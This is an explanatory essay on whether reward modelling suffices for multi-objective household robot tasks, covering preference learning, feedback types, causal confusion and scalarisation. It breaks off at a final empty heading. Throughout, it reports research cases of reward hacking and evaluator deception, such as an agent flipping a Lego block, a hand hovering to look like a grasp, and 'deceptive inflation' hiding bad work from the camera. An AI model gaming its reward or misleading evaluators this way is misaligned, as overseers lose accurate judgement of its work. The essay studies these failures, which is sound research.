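# Are existing reward modelling methods sufficient for household tasks with several objectives?

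## Why household tasks need a learned reward

Reward modelling is a way to train computer programs, including those that control robots, on tasks for which nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People judge examples of the program's behaviour, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements as a number. The first program then practises until the reward model predicts a high number for its behaviour. The method has worked well for language models, and roboticists now apply it to chores such as folding clothes and setting tables. Whether it works well enough for chores depends on what a household wants from them.

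When a household asks for the table to be cleared after dinner, it wants the table empty, the plates and glasses unbroken, the leftovers in the fridge, little noise if a child is asleep next door, and the job done in about ten minutes. Each of these is an objective, meaning one respect in which behaviour can be better or worse. Most people could add more if asked, such as not singeing a sleeve on the candle and not taking a glass that someone is still drinking from, but few would say more than "clear the table" when giving the instruction.

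### Learning from a number

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. A program called the policy takes in what the robot observes, such as camera images and the positions of its joints, and chooses the next movement. The robot moves, the scene changes, and the policy chooses again, often many times a second. The record of one attempt, from first observation to last, is a trajectory. At every step a reward function produces a number, the reward, and in the simplest case the score of the whole trajectory τ is the sum

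R(τ) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and r_T the reward at the last. (Many algorithms also shrink later rewards a little, so that the same reward counts for more if it comes sooner.) The learning algorithm runs the policy over and over and adjusts it so that movements which led to high totals become more likely.

Most of the trouble with hand-written rewards comes from two features of this set-up. First, the reward is the only guidance the algorithm gets about the chore, so if breaking a glass does not lower the reward, nothing in training discourages it. Second, the algorithm maximises the total reward, so a small reward that the robot can collect repeatedly may outweigh a large one that it can collect only once.

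Suppose an engineer gives a robot one point when the table is empty. The quickest way to earn the point is to sweep everything onto the floor, and a policy that does this scores as well as one that carries the dishes to the sink. *SLAC* (2025), which presents a method for reinforcement learning on real robots, includes a similar task, in which a robot with a bag in its left gripper sweeps rubbish off a table and into the bag. The paper lists three reward terms, for looking at the rubbish, moving towards it, and pushing it off the table. As listed, none of them depends on the bag. This reward may be adequate for rubbish, but it would not be adequate for clearing dinner plates.

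The engineer tries again and awards a point for every dish moved from the table to the kitchen. Carrying eight dishes once earns eight points, but carrying one plate back and forth earns a point on every trip to the kitchen until the attempt ends. Russell and Norvig (1995) gave the same warning in *Artificial Intelligence*, a standard textbook. They wrote that if a vacuum-cleaning agent is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up, a clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. They added that one wants to measure how clean the floor is, which is harder than weighing the dirt.

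Trained programs find shortcuts of this kind. DeepMind (2020) described an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking it. DeepMind had collected around 60 such cases by then.

An engineer can add terms to the reward, such as a penalty for breakage, a bonus for food in the fridge and a penalty for each minute taken. This helps with the failures the engineer has thought of, but it also makes the reward harder to get right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experienced practitioners to write rewards for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible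 not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, which is far fewer than a task at a dinner table would need. Yet 53% of the experts wrote rewards whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. Booth and colleagues attribute this partly to experts rating how good each situation was by itself, when the algorithm adds the ratings up over time. If an expert gives too many points for not being thirsty, as a step towards eating, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink.

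Language models now do much of the work of writing reward functions. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, a model writes the reward as code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. These rewards typically far outperform the ones people write, so the difficulty engineers have in writing rewards is no longer enough on its own to justify learning them. The remaining problem is that the model works from a task description, which usually states what to achieve but omits much of how to do it. From the instruction "clear the table", a capable language model can infer that the plates shouldn't be broken, but not whether a particular family keeps half a bowl of leftover rice.

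### From the cleaning robot to the reward model

The best-known statement of the problem is about a cleaning robot. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, imagined a robot that tidies up an office and used it to illustrate five ways in which a learning machine can cause accidents:

- It knocks over a vase because that is the faster route. This is a side effect, a change that the task did not require and that the people around would not want.
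- It earns reward for seeing no messes, so it closes its eyes. Or it earns reward for cleaning messes, so it makes some. The usual name for this is reward hacking.
- It should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and put aside a stray phone, but the people in the office have no time to check every such decision.
- It tries out ways of mopping, and one of them involves a wet mop and an electrical socket.
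- It learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous on a factory floor.

The mop and factory-floor examples involve hazards of the learning process. The vase, closed-eyes and wrapper examples involve faults in the objective or in how often anyone can check it, which a better reward might fix. Amodei and colleagues' point about the vase applies to any list of penalties: a designer can penalise breaking the vase, but a room contains many similar things, and it may not be feasible to name them all. For the wrapper, they observed that the true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can supply that judgement for every training attempt, so designers rely on signals that are easier to obtain, such as visible dirt on the floor. One remedy they suggested was to train a model to predict the user's judgement and use its predictions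 wherever that judgement is missing.

A year later several researchers, two of them from the same group of authors, showed this working at scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, opened with household examples. It is not clear, they wrote, how to construct a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg out of a robot's sensor readings. Their alternative was a loop with three steps:

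1. Collect feedback. The current policy makes some attempts, and people watch pairs of short clips from them and pick the better clip of each pair.
2. Fit the reward model. A neural network adjusts its scores until the clips that people preferred tend to score higher (the Bradley-Terry model links the difference in scores to the chance of a preference).
3. Train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the reward.

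The improved policy then makes new attempts, people compare those, and the cycle repeats. People judged less than 1% of what the policy did, and the reward model scored the rest. With 700 comparisons from a person, training nearly matched the results of training on the true reward across a set of simulated robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that would be hard to specify with a formula. None of these tasks was a household chore, and the contractors who gave feedback on the standard tasks worked from a one- or two-sentence description of a fairly simple goal.

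In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) named the approach and stated two assumptions behind it. The first is that a model can learn what users intend to a sufficiently high accuracy. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour. The second assumption mostly seems to hold for setting a dinner table, since a person who could never program a robot arm can tell in seconds that a plate is missing. It is weaker for events that leave no trace, such as the gripper squeezing a glass almost to breaking. Leike and colleagues considered only one agent and one user, and left open how to combine the wishes of several people. That problem matters for household tasks because homes often have several people in them, who don't always agree.

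### Three difficulties that often run together

There are at least three reasons to want a better reward in robot learning, and they require different remedies. Papers tend to give only one, that "reward design is hard".

One reason household tasks need a learned reward is that their outcomes are hard to specify. When a group at Stanford built BEHAVIOR, a set of 100 simulated household tasks, deciding what would count as success was a large part of the work. Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the "North Star" for Domestic Robotics Field* (2021) gives the example of cleaning a countertop, where the robot needs some way to detect that the counter is clean and declare it so. Similarly, people can easily tell leftovers from scraps but would struggle to define the difference.

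The objectives also conflict. Even with perfect sensors for every objective at the dinner table, including breakage, noise and time, an engineer would still have to decide how much extra time to accept for less noise. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) discuss the related chore of setting a table. They say a good reward for it has to cover the layout of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, the comfort of people nearby (no knife should point at anyone) and speed. If one attempt is faster and another is safer, it is unclear which one a person should call better overall. Someone has to decide how to weigh speed against safety, and two households may decide differently.

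The remaining difficulty is the length of the tasks. Clearing a table for six might take twenty separate pick-ups. A beginner policy that gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, would clear the whole table about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward given only at the end. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that successes are rare in long tasks and that the robot makes many decisions before it receives any useful feedback. The common answer is a progress reward, a score for how far the task has advanced at a given moment.

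A task can have one of these difficulties without the others. A game of chess is long but has a clear outcome, while pouring a glass of wine takes seconds but already involves a trade-off between speed and spills. A method that addresses one difficulty can therefore leave the others unsolved. Progress rewards are the clearest example. They provide feedback sooner, but Torne and colleagues object that existing ones measure how far the task has got and ignore how the robot did it. Under such a reward, a robot can score highly even if it slams each plate into the sink.

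### What would count as sufficient

A reward model can be sufficient in one sense but not in another. Three tests seem to capture what a household needs.

A reward model's scores should rank behaviour as the household would. If one attempt clears the table in six minutes but chips a plate, and another takes twelve minutes and chips nothing, the model should give the higher score to whichever attempt the household prefers. Researchers can check this without training a robot by holding back some human comparisons and counting how often the model's scores match them.

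The score should also stay right when a policy trains on it. This is harder because the policy searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that the model has never seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons before training began, the agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, following earlier work, defines the best reward as the R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy produced by training on R and F is the designer's own assessment of a policy. This criterion does not measure R's accuracy on a fixed set of videos. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about progress rewards, arguing that an accurate estimator of progress may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and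 that a reward may improve a policy without representing progress faithfully. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases of reward hacking and similar surprises, most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. *CriticHack* (2026), a recent robot experiment, found that training on a learned visual reward could make attempts on the wrong object more frequent.

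Finally, the score should cover how the robot did the chore as well as whether it did it. Leike and colleagues describe reward modelling as learning the "what" separately from the "how", but by "how" they mean the skill of moving the arm, which the policy learns. Quiet and care are part of what the household wants, so they belong in the reward. A robot can succeed at a task without taking care. For example, in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a reward written by a language model was used to train a simulated care robot to scratch a patient's itch. The policy did well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

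It may be hard even to tell whether this last test has been passed. Two of that paper's authors watched videos of trained policies and rated each for completion and for naturalness (did it do the task the way one would expect?). Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Two raters are very few, and both had worked on the project. Still, the difficulty is probably partly general, because video leaves out some of what matters. Their completion ratings followed the benchmark closely on tabletop tasks, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation fell to 0.36 on the care tasks, where success depends on things like contact force that a camera hardly shows. Noise is even harder to judge from silent video, where a stack of plates that lands with a crash can look much the same as one that lands softly.

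## Turning human feedback into a reward model

A reward model's scores are arbitrary at first. Training corrects them, usually using preference comparisons, in which a person chooses between two clips. A single comparison provides very little information, so the method relies on an assumption about how people's choices relate to rewards.

### From a choice to a number

In Christiano and colleagues' system, a person compares two clips, each one to two seconds long, and either picks the better one, calls them equal, or marks them as impossible to compare. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs marked as impossible to compare.

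Suppose both clips show a robot taking a wine glass off the dinner table, and in clip B it also knocks a fork to the floor. The reward model gives a number to every step of each clip and adds them up to the totals R_A and R_B. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the two totals into the probability that a person will choose A:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

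If R_A is 3 and R_B is 2, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are. For each comparison, this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

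loss = −log P(chosen clip over rejected clip)

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses over all comparisons, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Surprising choices have a larger effect, so a choice of B pushes the difference down with a strength of 0.73, while a choice of A pushes it up with a strength of only 0.27. If people choose A in 73 out of 100 such comparisons, the pushes cancel out and the difference stays at 1. The calculation is the same whether the split comes from one person choosing inconsistently or from several people disagreeing.

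The person does not label individual steps, such as the moment when the fork fell, so the network has to learn from many comparisons what the steps in the rejected clips have in common.

People also choose the wrong clip by mistake. When two clips' scores differ by 10, the plain formula gives the worse clip about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being chosen, so a single mistake produces a loss of 10 and can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice at 5% or more and the loss from a single comparison at 3 or less.

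### What comparisons leave open

If one clip's total reward is 1 higher than another's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers it, and this prediction stays the same if both totals rise by 100. A reward model can therefore learn from comparisons how much better one clip is than another, but not how good either is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that even unlimited comparisons from a person who sees everything and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly determine each trajectory's total reward only up to an additive constant. Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned rewards to average zero.

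The constant does no harm if every attempt lasts equally long, but chores end when they are finished. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, describes the problem this causes. Suppose the household's true reward is −1 for every second until the table is clear. A model that gives +1 per second predicts the same choices between clips of equal length, because the extra 2 per second raises both totals by the same amount, but the best policy under that reward is never to finish. In the paper's small grid tasks, the standard method performed catastrophically without a workaround. Knox and colleagues suggest that this problem may be partly why researchers so often force every attempt to run for the same time.

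Comparisons can also fail to show how strong a preference is. Adapting an example from Knox and colleagues, suppose a robot can carry the plates one at a time, for a reward of 0, or all in one stack. Half the time the stack arrives safely and saves several minutes, and half the time it falls, for a reward of −10. If people always prefer the safe stack to single plates, and single plates to the fallen stack, their choices will be the same whether the saved minutes are worth 9 or 11. But the robot should carry the stack only if they are worth 11, because its average reward is then +0.5 rather than −0.5. The Bradley-Terry model can distinguish these cases only if people are somewhat inconsistent, because it estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose against it. The accuracy of that estimate depends on whether their inconsistency follows the pattern the model assumes.

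### Other kinds of feedback

People can give a robot many kinds of feedback besides a preference between two clips. Each kind carries different information, and a reward model can be trained on most of them with the same loss once a programmer restates them as comparisons.

| Feedback | Example at the dinner table | What the learner gets | How it enters training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Clip A is better than clip B | Which is better, but not whether either is good | Bradley-Terry loss |
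| Rating | "Seven out of ten" | The quality of one attempt on a fixed scale | Squared gap between predicted total and rating |
| Demonstration | A person guides the arm through stacking the plates | One good way to do it, but not how bad the others are | Bradley-Terry loss, with the demonstration preferred to random behaviour |
| Correction | A person moves the gripper from the rim of a glass to the stem | A better version of this attempt | Bradley-Terry loss, with the corrected version preferred to the original |
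| Description | "Holding glasses by the rim is bad" | The value of a whole class of situations | Squared gap, or Bradley-Terry loss if a person compares two descriptions |
| Mark of progress | A click when a plate reaches the sink, another when a fork falls | When things got better or worse | Bradley-Terry loss between two moments of one attempt |

Comparisons became the standard largely because people find them easier than giving scores. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested whether comparisons are also the most informative kind of feedback. They trained reward models on each kind in the table except marks of progress, plus a sixth kind, comparisons between descriptions. They then used these reward models to train policies in ten simulated environments: six with moving bodies, three with driving tasks and one with a robot-arm task. Other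 kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best.

A program with access to the ground-truth reward generated all of this feedback, which probably made the descriptions look more useful than they would be coming from people. Each "description" was the average true reward over a cluster of similar steps, which is far more exact than a remark about holding glasses. The demonstrations came from expert policies, which are more consistent than a tired parent guiding a robot arm would be.

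Metz and colleagues combined the kinds of feedback by averaging the predictions of all six reward models, with mixed results. For one simulated runner this matched the best single kind, but for a simulated walker it did no better than the average of the single kinds. They also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well a policy trained on it performed. One environment had a high correlation but a mediocre policy, while another produced a policy nearly as good as an expert despite a low correlation. Mixing ratings, corrections and comparisons might therefore give a household a better reward model, but checking this would require training a policy on it.

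### Marks of progress in a simulated house

DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) was the largest early test of marks of progress. The agents operated in a simulated 3D playhouse and followed spoken-style requests such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. The researchers gave up on comparing whole attempts because open-ended sessions differ too much in their rooms, conversations and tasks. Starting both attempts from the same scene would help, but that is tedious with a physical robot because somebody would have to lay the table again each time.

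Instead, people watched recordings of five-minute sessions and clicked wherever the agent made progress or went backwards. They made 5.1 million marks across some 365,000 sessions, or about 14 per session. The reward model learned a utility U(t), a score for how well things stood at time t given everything up to then. Training used pairs of moments from the same session. If all the marks between them were positive, the later moment counted as preferred, and if all were negative, the earlier one did. Pairs with both kinds of marks between them were excluded. The loss is otherwise the same as for two clips. Abramson and colleagues called the method Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry.

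The reward for each step was the change in utility:

r_t = U(t+1) − U(t)

These changes add up to the final utility minus the initial utility. A robot that carries a plate to the kitchen, back to the table and to the kitchen again therefore gains nothing from the extra trips, as long as the model assigns a lower utility when the plate returns to the table. This is an improvement on rewarding each delivery.

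The agents first learned by imitating people, then trained on the learned reward while the simulator replayed recorded human instructions. In live sessions with people, the resulting agent succeeded 89% of the time, or 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). When asked to place one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as an agent trained by imitation alone. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 situations taken from real sessions. After two rounds of collecting marks and retraining for requests to build a tower, the agent scored better than people did on that task.

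Abramson and colleagues saw two weaknesses that matter for chores. People tend to mark what looks good or bad in the moment, so an agent may avoid a step that looks like a setback even when the task needs it, such as taking clean plates out of the dishwasher to make room for dirty ones. The method also gives every mark equal weight, so a dropped napkin counts as much as a broken glass unless the person clicks more often for the glass.

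### Judging the decision or the result

The Bradley-Terry loss, as roboticists normally use it, assumes that people choose the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues doubt this. They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available decisions. When actions have predictable effects, the formula is

regret = V(start) − (rewards during the clip + V(end))

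where V is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from that situation.

Two clips show how the standard model and a model based on regret differ. In clip A, a robot holding a full glass securely loosens its fingers, and the clip ends as the glass begins to slip. In clip B, a glass is already tipping over, and the robot catches it with a loud clink. Suppose the reward is −20 for a broken glass, −1 for the clink and 10 for the rest of the chore. The rewards within the clips total 0 for A and −1 for B. The gap is 1, so the standard model predicts that 73% of people prefer A, the clip in which the glass is about to break. Clip A starts at a value of 10 and ends at −10, so its regret is 20. Clip B starts at 9, loses 1 and ends at 10, so its regret is 0. The model based on regret therefore predicts that nearly everyone prefers B, which seems right.

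Knox and colleagues tested this with 50 participants. They taught them a game in which a van delivers goods on a 10-by-10 grid, explained its rewards in dollars, and collected 1,812 preferences between short clips. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62, where random guessing gives 0.69. Rewards learned under either model led to near-optimal policies when the sample was large, but the regret model's did so more often when it was small. This would matter for a household that won't answer hundreds of questions.

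However, computing regret requires V, which depends on the best policy for a reward that the learner does not yet know. Knox and colleagues approximated V using a set of policies prepared in advance, which worked for a grid game with a simple reward. For a robot arm handling crockery, preparing those policies might be as hard as the original problem. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best decision when they see it. They probably do when a glass is slipping, but perhaps not when the decision is what order to stack twelve plates in.

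### What the evaluator cannot see

Whatever form their feedback takes, people can only judge what they are shown. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an announcement of the work by Christiano and colleagues, described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover in front of it instead. Evaluators approved because this looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

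Lang and colleagues analysed the general case in which evaluators see only part of the scene. Ordinary training then maximises how good a trajectory looks to the evaluator, which may differ from how good it is. They define two resulting faults, neither of which requires the robot to intend anything. In deceptive inflation, the policy raises its apparent score by making the evaluator overestimate it more, as when a robot scrubs a non-stick pan with steel wool while its body blocks the camera. In overjustification, the policy makes itself look less bad than the evaluator would otherwise assume, but performs worse overall as a result, as when a robot takes an hour to clear the table because it holds every glass up to the camera to show that it is unbroken.

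Lang and colleagues proved that a policy that only looks best has at least one of the two faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same recording. Collecting more human comparisons doesn't help, because the proof already allows for an unlimited number.

Lang and colleagues' remedy is to model what the evaluator believes. If a programmer knows what probability the evaluator assigns to each possible course of events after watching the video, training can fit rewards to those believed events instead of the actual ones. They tested this in four toy cases in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. Ordinary training failed in all four. The belief-aware version found the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

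The remedy could not fix the remaining failure because a successful installation left the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so no feedback could distinguish the two cases. Likewise, if a gentle grip and a crushing grip look identical on video, we can learn only a blend of how much the household values each from the evaluator's answers.

Spelling out beliefs about every possible course of events is also unrealistic, and Lang and Forré (2025) propose a simpler version in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the ball is in the hand", each with a strength. The evaluator's feedback is then

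feedback = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (how much the evaluator likes it)

For the robot hand, the learner would attribute the evaluator's approval to grasping the ball, which the evaluator believed had happened, rather than to hovering in front of it. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to represent such beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

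For kitchen tasks, showing evaluators more of what happened seems more practical than modelling their beliefs more accurately. A second camera, a microphone or a display of the gripper's force gives them information that no model of their beliefs can recover. This information takes longer to check, though, and people who judge a clip in four seconds may not look at a force graph.

### Features that only accompany good behaviour

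A reward model can go wrong through what researchers call causal confusion, even when the evaluator sees everything and never makes a mistake. For example, if tidy attempts in the training clips mostly happened in daylight, brightness predicts people's choices almost as well as tidiness does, and nothing in the loss favours the right explanation.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied learning rewards from preferences in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Their simulated tasks included two assistive ones, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm, and one that only required reaching a target. For each task, they used the ground-truth reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a policy on the reward model.

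| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, so the policies failed because of a faulty reward rather than too little training.

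The feeding task shows how this happens. In most of the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned something closer to "further in this direction is better" than to the intended rule, "closer to the mouth is better". Both rules give the same ranking as long as the spoon is in front of the face. Policy training then moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it, where the learned reward was higher still. Few, if any, of the training attempts had gone behind the head, so a model could score well on the accuracy test and still be wrong there.

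Several obvious remedies helped less than one might expect. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 6% to 60%, but at scratching only from 0% to 1%. Larger reward models did not reliably help either. When Tien and colleagues penalised the policy for straying from the training data, performance got worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds in the reaching task, did help. Giving the scratching model a direct signal that a scratch had happened also helped, because the model had failed to derive one from positions and forces. Both of these remedies require someone to know in advance which features matter, and a feature that the model never receives is a separate problem.

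The same confusion affects reward models for chatbots, which can learn to favour long answers or a certain style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proposes splitting the model's internal description of an answer into parts that are relevant and irrelevant to quality, then filtering out the irrelevant part. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) changes the training data instead. A language model lists the qualities that matter and writes pairs of answers that differ in just one of them. It also writes pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways, which count as ties. This improved average accuracy on a standard test, RewardBench, by up to 5.4%. Text is easy to rewrite like this. For a robot, the equivalent would be the same chore with different lighting or plates, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but laborious in a real kitchen.

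Another remedy is to ask people why they chose as they did. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should fetch a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the model may learn to reward red boxes rather than large ones. A short reason, "because the box is larger", could resolve this ambiguity.

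The method represents both the trajectory and the reason as lists of numbers in a shared space, then splits the trajectory's list into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it. Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the first part. The stricter of two versions also trains the second part to contribute the same reward to both clips, so that only the stated reason can explain the choice.

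Hwang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in which a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and for the test they swapped the colours. With camera images as input, a standard model trained only on the picking task predicted 17% of preferences correctly after the swap, far worse than guessing. A standard model trained on four tasks reached 53%, and the strict version with reasons reached 96%. Reasons also helped when only a quarter of the comparisons had one. With that share, in a version of the picking task that used object positions instead of images, accuracy after the swap was 78%, compared with 54% for a standard model without reasons.

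The variety of tasks probably contributed much to this result. A network can't learn what "larger" looks like from the words "the cube is larger" alone, and if large cubes had been red in every task, it could have matched the stated reason to colour just as well as to size. A household would therefore need to explain its choices across several chores or settings. The preferences and reasons in these experiments also came from a program that always named a true cause. People give vaguer reasons, such as "it looked more careful", and sometimes name the wrong cause.

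## What a single score cannot express

Suppose a reward model avoids all of these faults: the evaluators saw everything, made no mistakes and gave true reasons. The model still produces one number per attempt, while the household wanted several things. Scalarisation is the step that combines the scores for several objectives into one number, usually by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × tidiness + w₂ × care

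The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each objective counts. A reward model that learns from overall preferences does not compute this sum explicitly, but its score must still reflect a trade-off between the objectives.

### Three ways to clear a table

Suppose a robot could learn any of three policies for clearing the dinner table, and the household can score each from 0 to 10 for tidiness and for care.

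| Policy | Tidiness | Care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | An empty table and a lot of broken glass |
| B | 0 | 10 | Nothing broken, because the robot touched nothing |
| C | 4 | 4 | Plates gone, serving dishes still there, two chips |

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines one policy as dominating another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. None of these three policies dominates another. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front. A sensible household would choose from the front, but the front alone doesn't determine which policy to choose.

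Suppose policy A scores 10 for tidiness and 0 for care, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If tidiness has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores are 10w for A, 10(1 − w) for B and 4 for C. A or B always scores at least 5, so C never comes first, yet a household that wants some of both may well prefer it. C does come first if each policy is judged by its lower score, which is 0 for A and B and 4 for C. C loses under every weighting because it is a rather poor compromise. If it had scored 6 on both, it would have come first for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

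One objection to this example is that the robot could flip a coin before dinner and follow A on heads and B on tails. Its scores would then average (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may be random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that even for many non-linear scoring rules, the best policy is a mixture of no more non-random policies than there are objectives. But equal weights don't favor the coin flip over A or B, since all three score 5, so training could just as well end with the broken glass.

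The choice also depends on whether the household scores the average outcome or averages the scores of the outcomes, a distinction that *gTLO* (2022), a paper on non-linear methods, draws. Under the worse-score rule, the coin flip's average outcome of (5, 5) scores 5 and beats C. But every evening ends at either (10, 0) or (0, 10) and scores 0, so the average score is 0 and C wins. Scoring the average outcome seems fine for electricity use, which evens out over a month, but most people would probably score dinner each evening.

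### When one reward per step is enough

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that if a weighted sum cannot express a way of combining objectives, no other Markovian reward can either. Markovian rewards depend only on the current situation and action, and most reward models are of this type.

Skalse and Abate studied tasks with several reward functions, R₁ to R_k, one per objective. For each policy π, J₁(π) to J_k(π) are the average total rewards it earns on those objectives, with later rewards counting for a little less. A rule ranks all policies using only these totals. They asked when a single per-step reward R would rank every policy in the same order. They required the whole ranking to match, not just the best policy, because robot training rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to guide the choice among imperfect ones.

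The answer is that this works only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + w_kR_k(s, a)

where s is the situation and a is the action. The argument has three steps:

1. For any policy, count how often it takes each action in each situation, again discounting later steps. The policy's total under any reward is each count times the reward for that action, added up. So every total, including the total under R, is a linear function of the counts.
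2. The rule looks only at J₁ to J_k. If two policies tie on all of these, the rule ranks them equally, so R must give them the same total.
3. Any change in the counts that leaves J₁ to J_k alone must therefore leave the total under R alone too. The only linear functions with this property are weighted sums of J₁ to J_k (give or take a constant).

The full proof also shows that the policies' counts cover enough ground for step 3 to hold in every direction. Apart from trivial cases, the theorem rules out several instructions that a household might reasonably give:

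- Do as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst.
- Put care first, and use tidiness only to break ties.
- Be as quick as possible while keeping average breakages below a limit.
- Meet as many of our minimum standards as you can.

Under the worst-objective rule, a robot that has been tidy but rough for ten minutes should now take care, while one that has been careful but slow should now clear the table. A reward that depends only on the current step is the same in both cases, so it cannot express the rule.

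The standard is demanding, because a reward that leads to the right best policy still fails if it ranks two bad policies in the wrong order. Skalse and Abate also leave open how much a household would lose by using the nearest weighted sum, and for many chores the loss may be small.

They proved a similar result about risk. A policy that reliably earns 5 may be preferable to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this by making each extra point worth less, for instance by taking the square root of the total. The safe policy then scores 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. But no per-step reward adds up to the square root of another reward's total on every conceivable trajectory. If two per-step rewards rank all trajectories the same way, their totals differ only by a constant and a change of scale. (The proof assumes that each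 step counts at least half as much as the one before, which is nearly always true in practice.)

Skalse and Abate's third result is about what they call modal tasks, which depend on what the robot could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction that the robot should always be able to return to where it started. The household version is "Never make it impossible to undo". If the robot goes out onto the balcony and pulls the door shut behind it, this is harmless in a home where the door has a handle on both sides, but the robot is stuck if the only handle is on the inside. No ordinary reward matches the instruction in all homes, although one does for any single home that an engineer knows completely, because the engineer can list every irreversible action and penalise it.

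### The case for a single number

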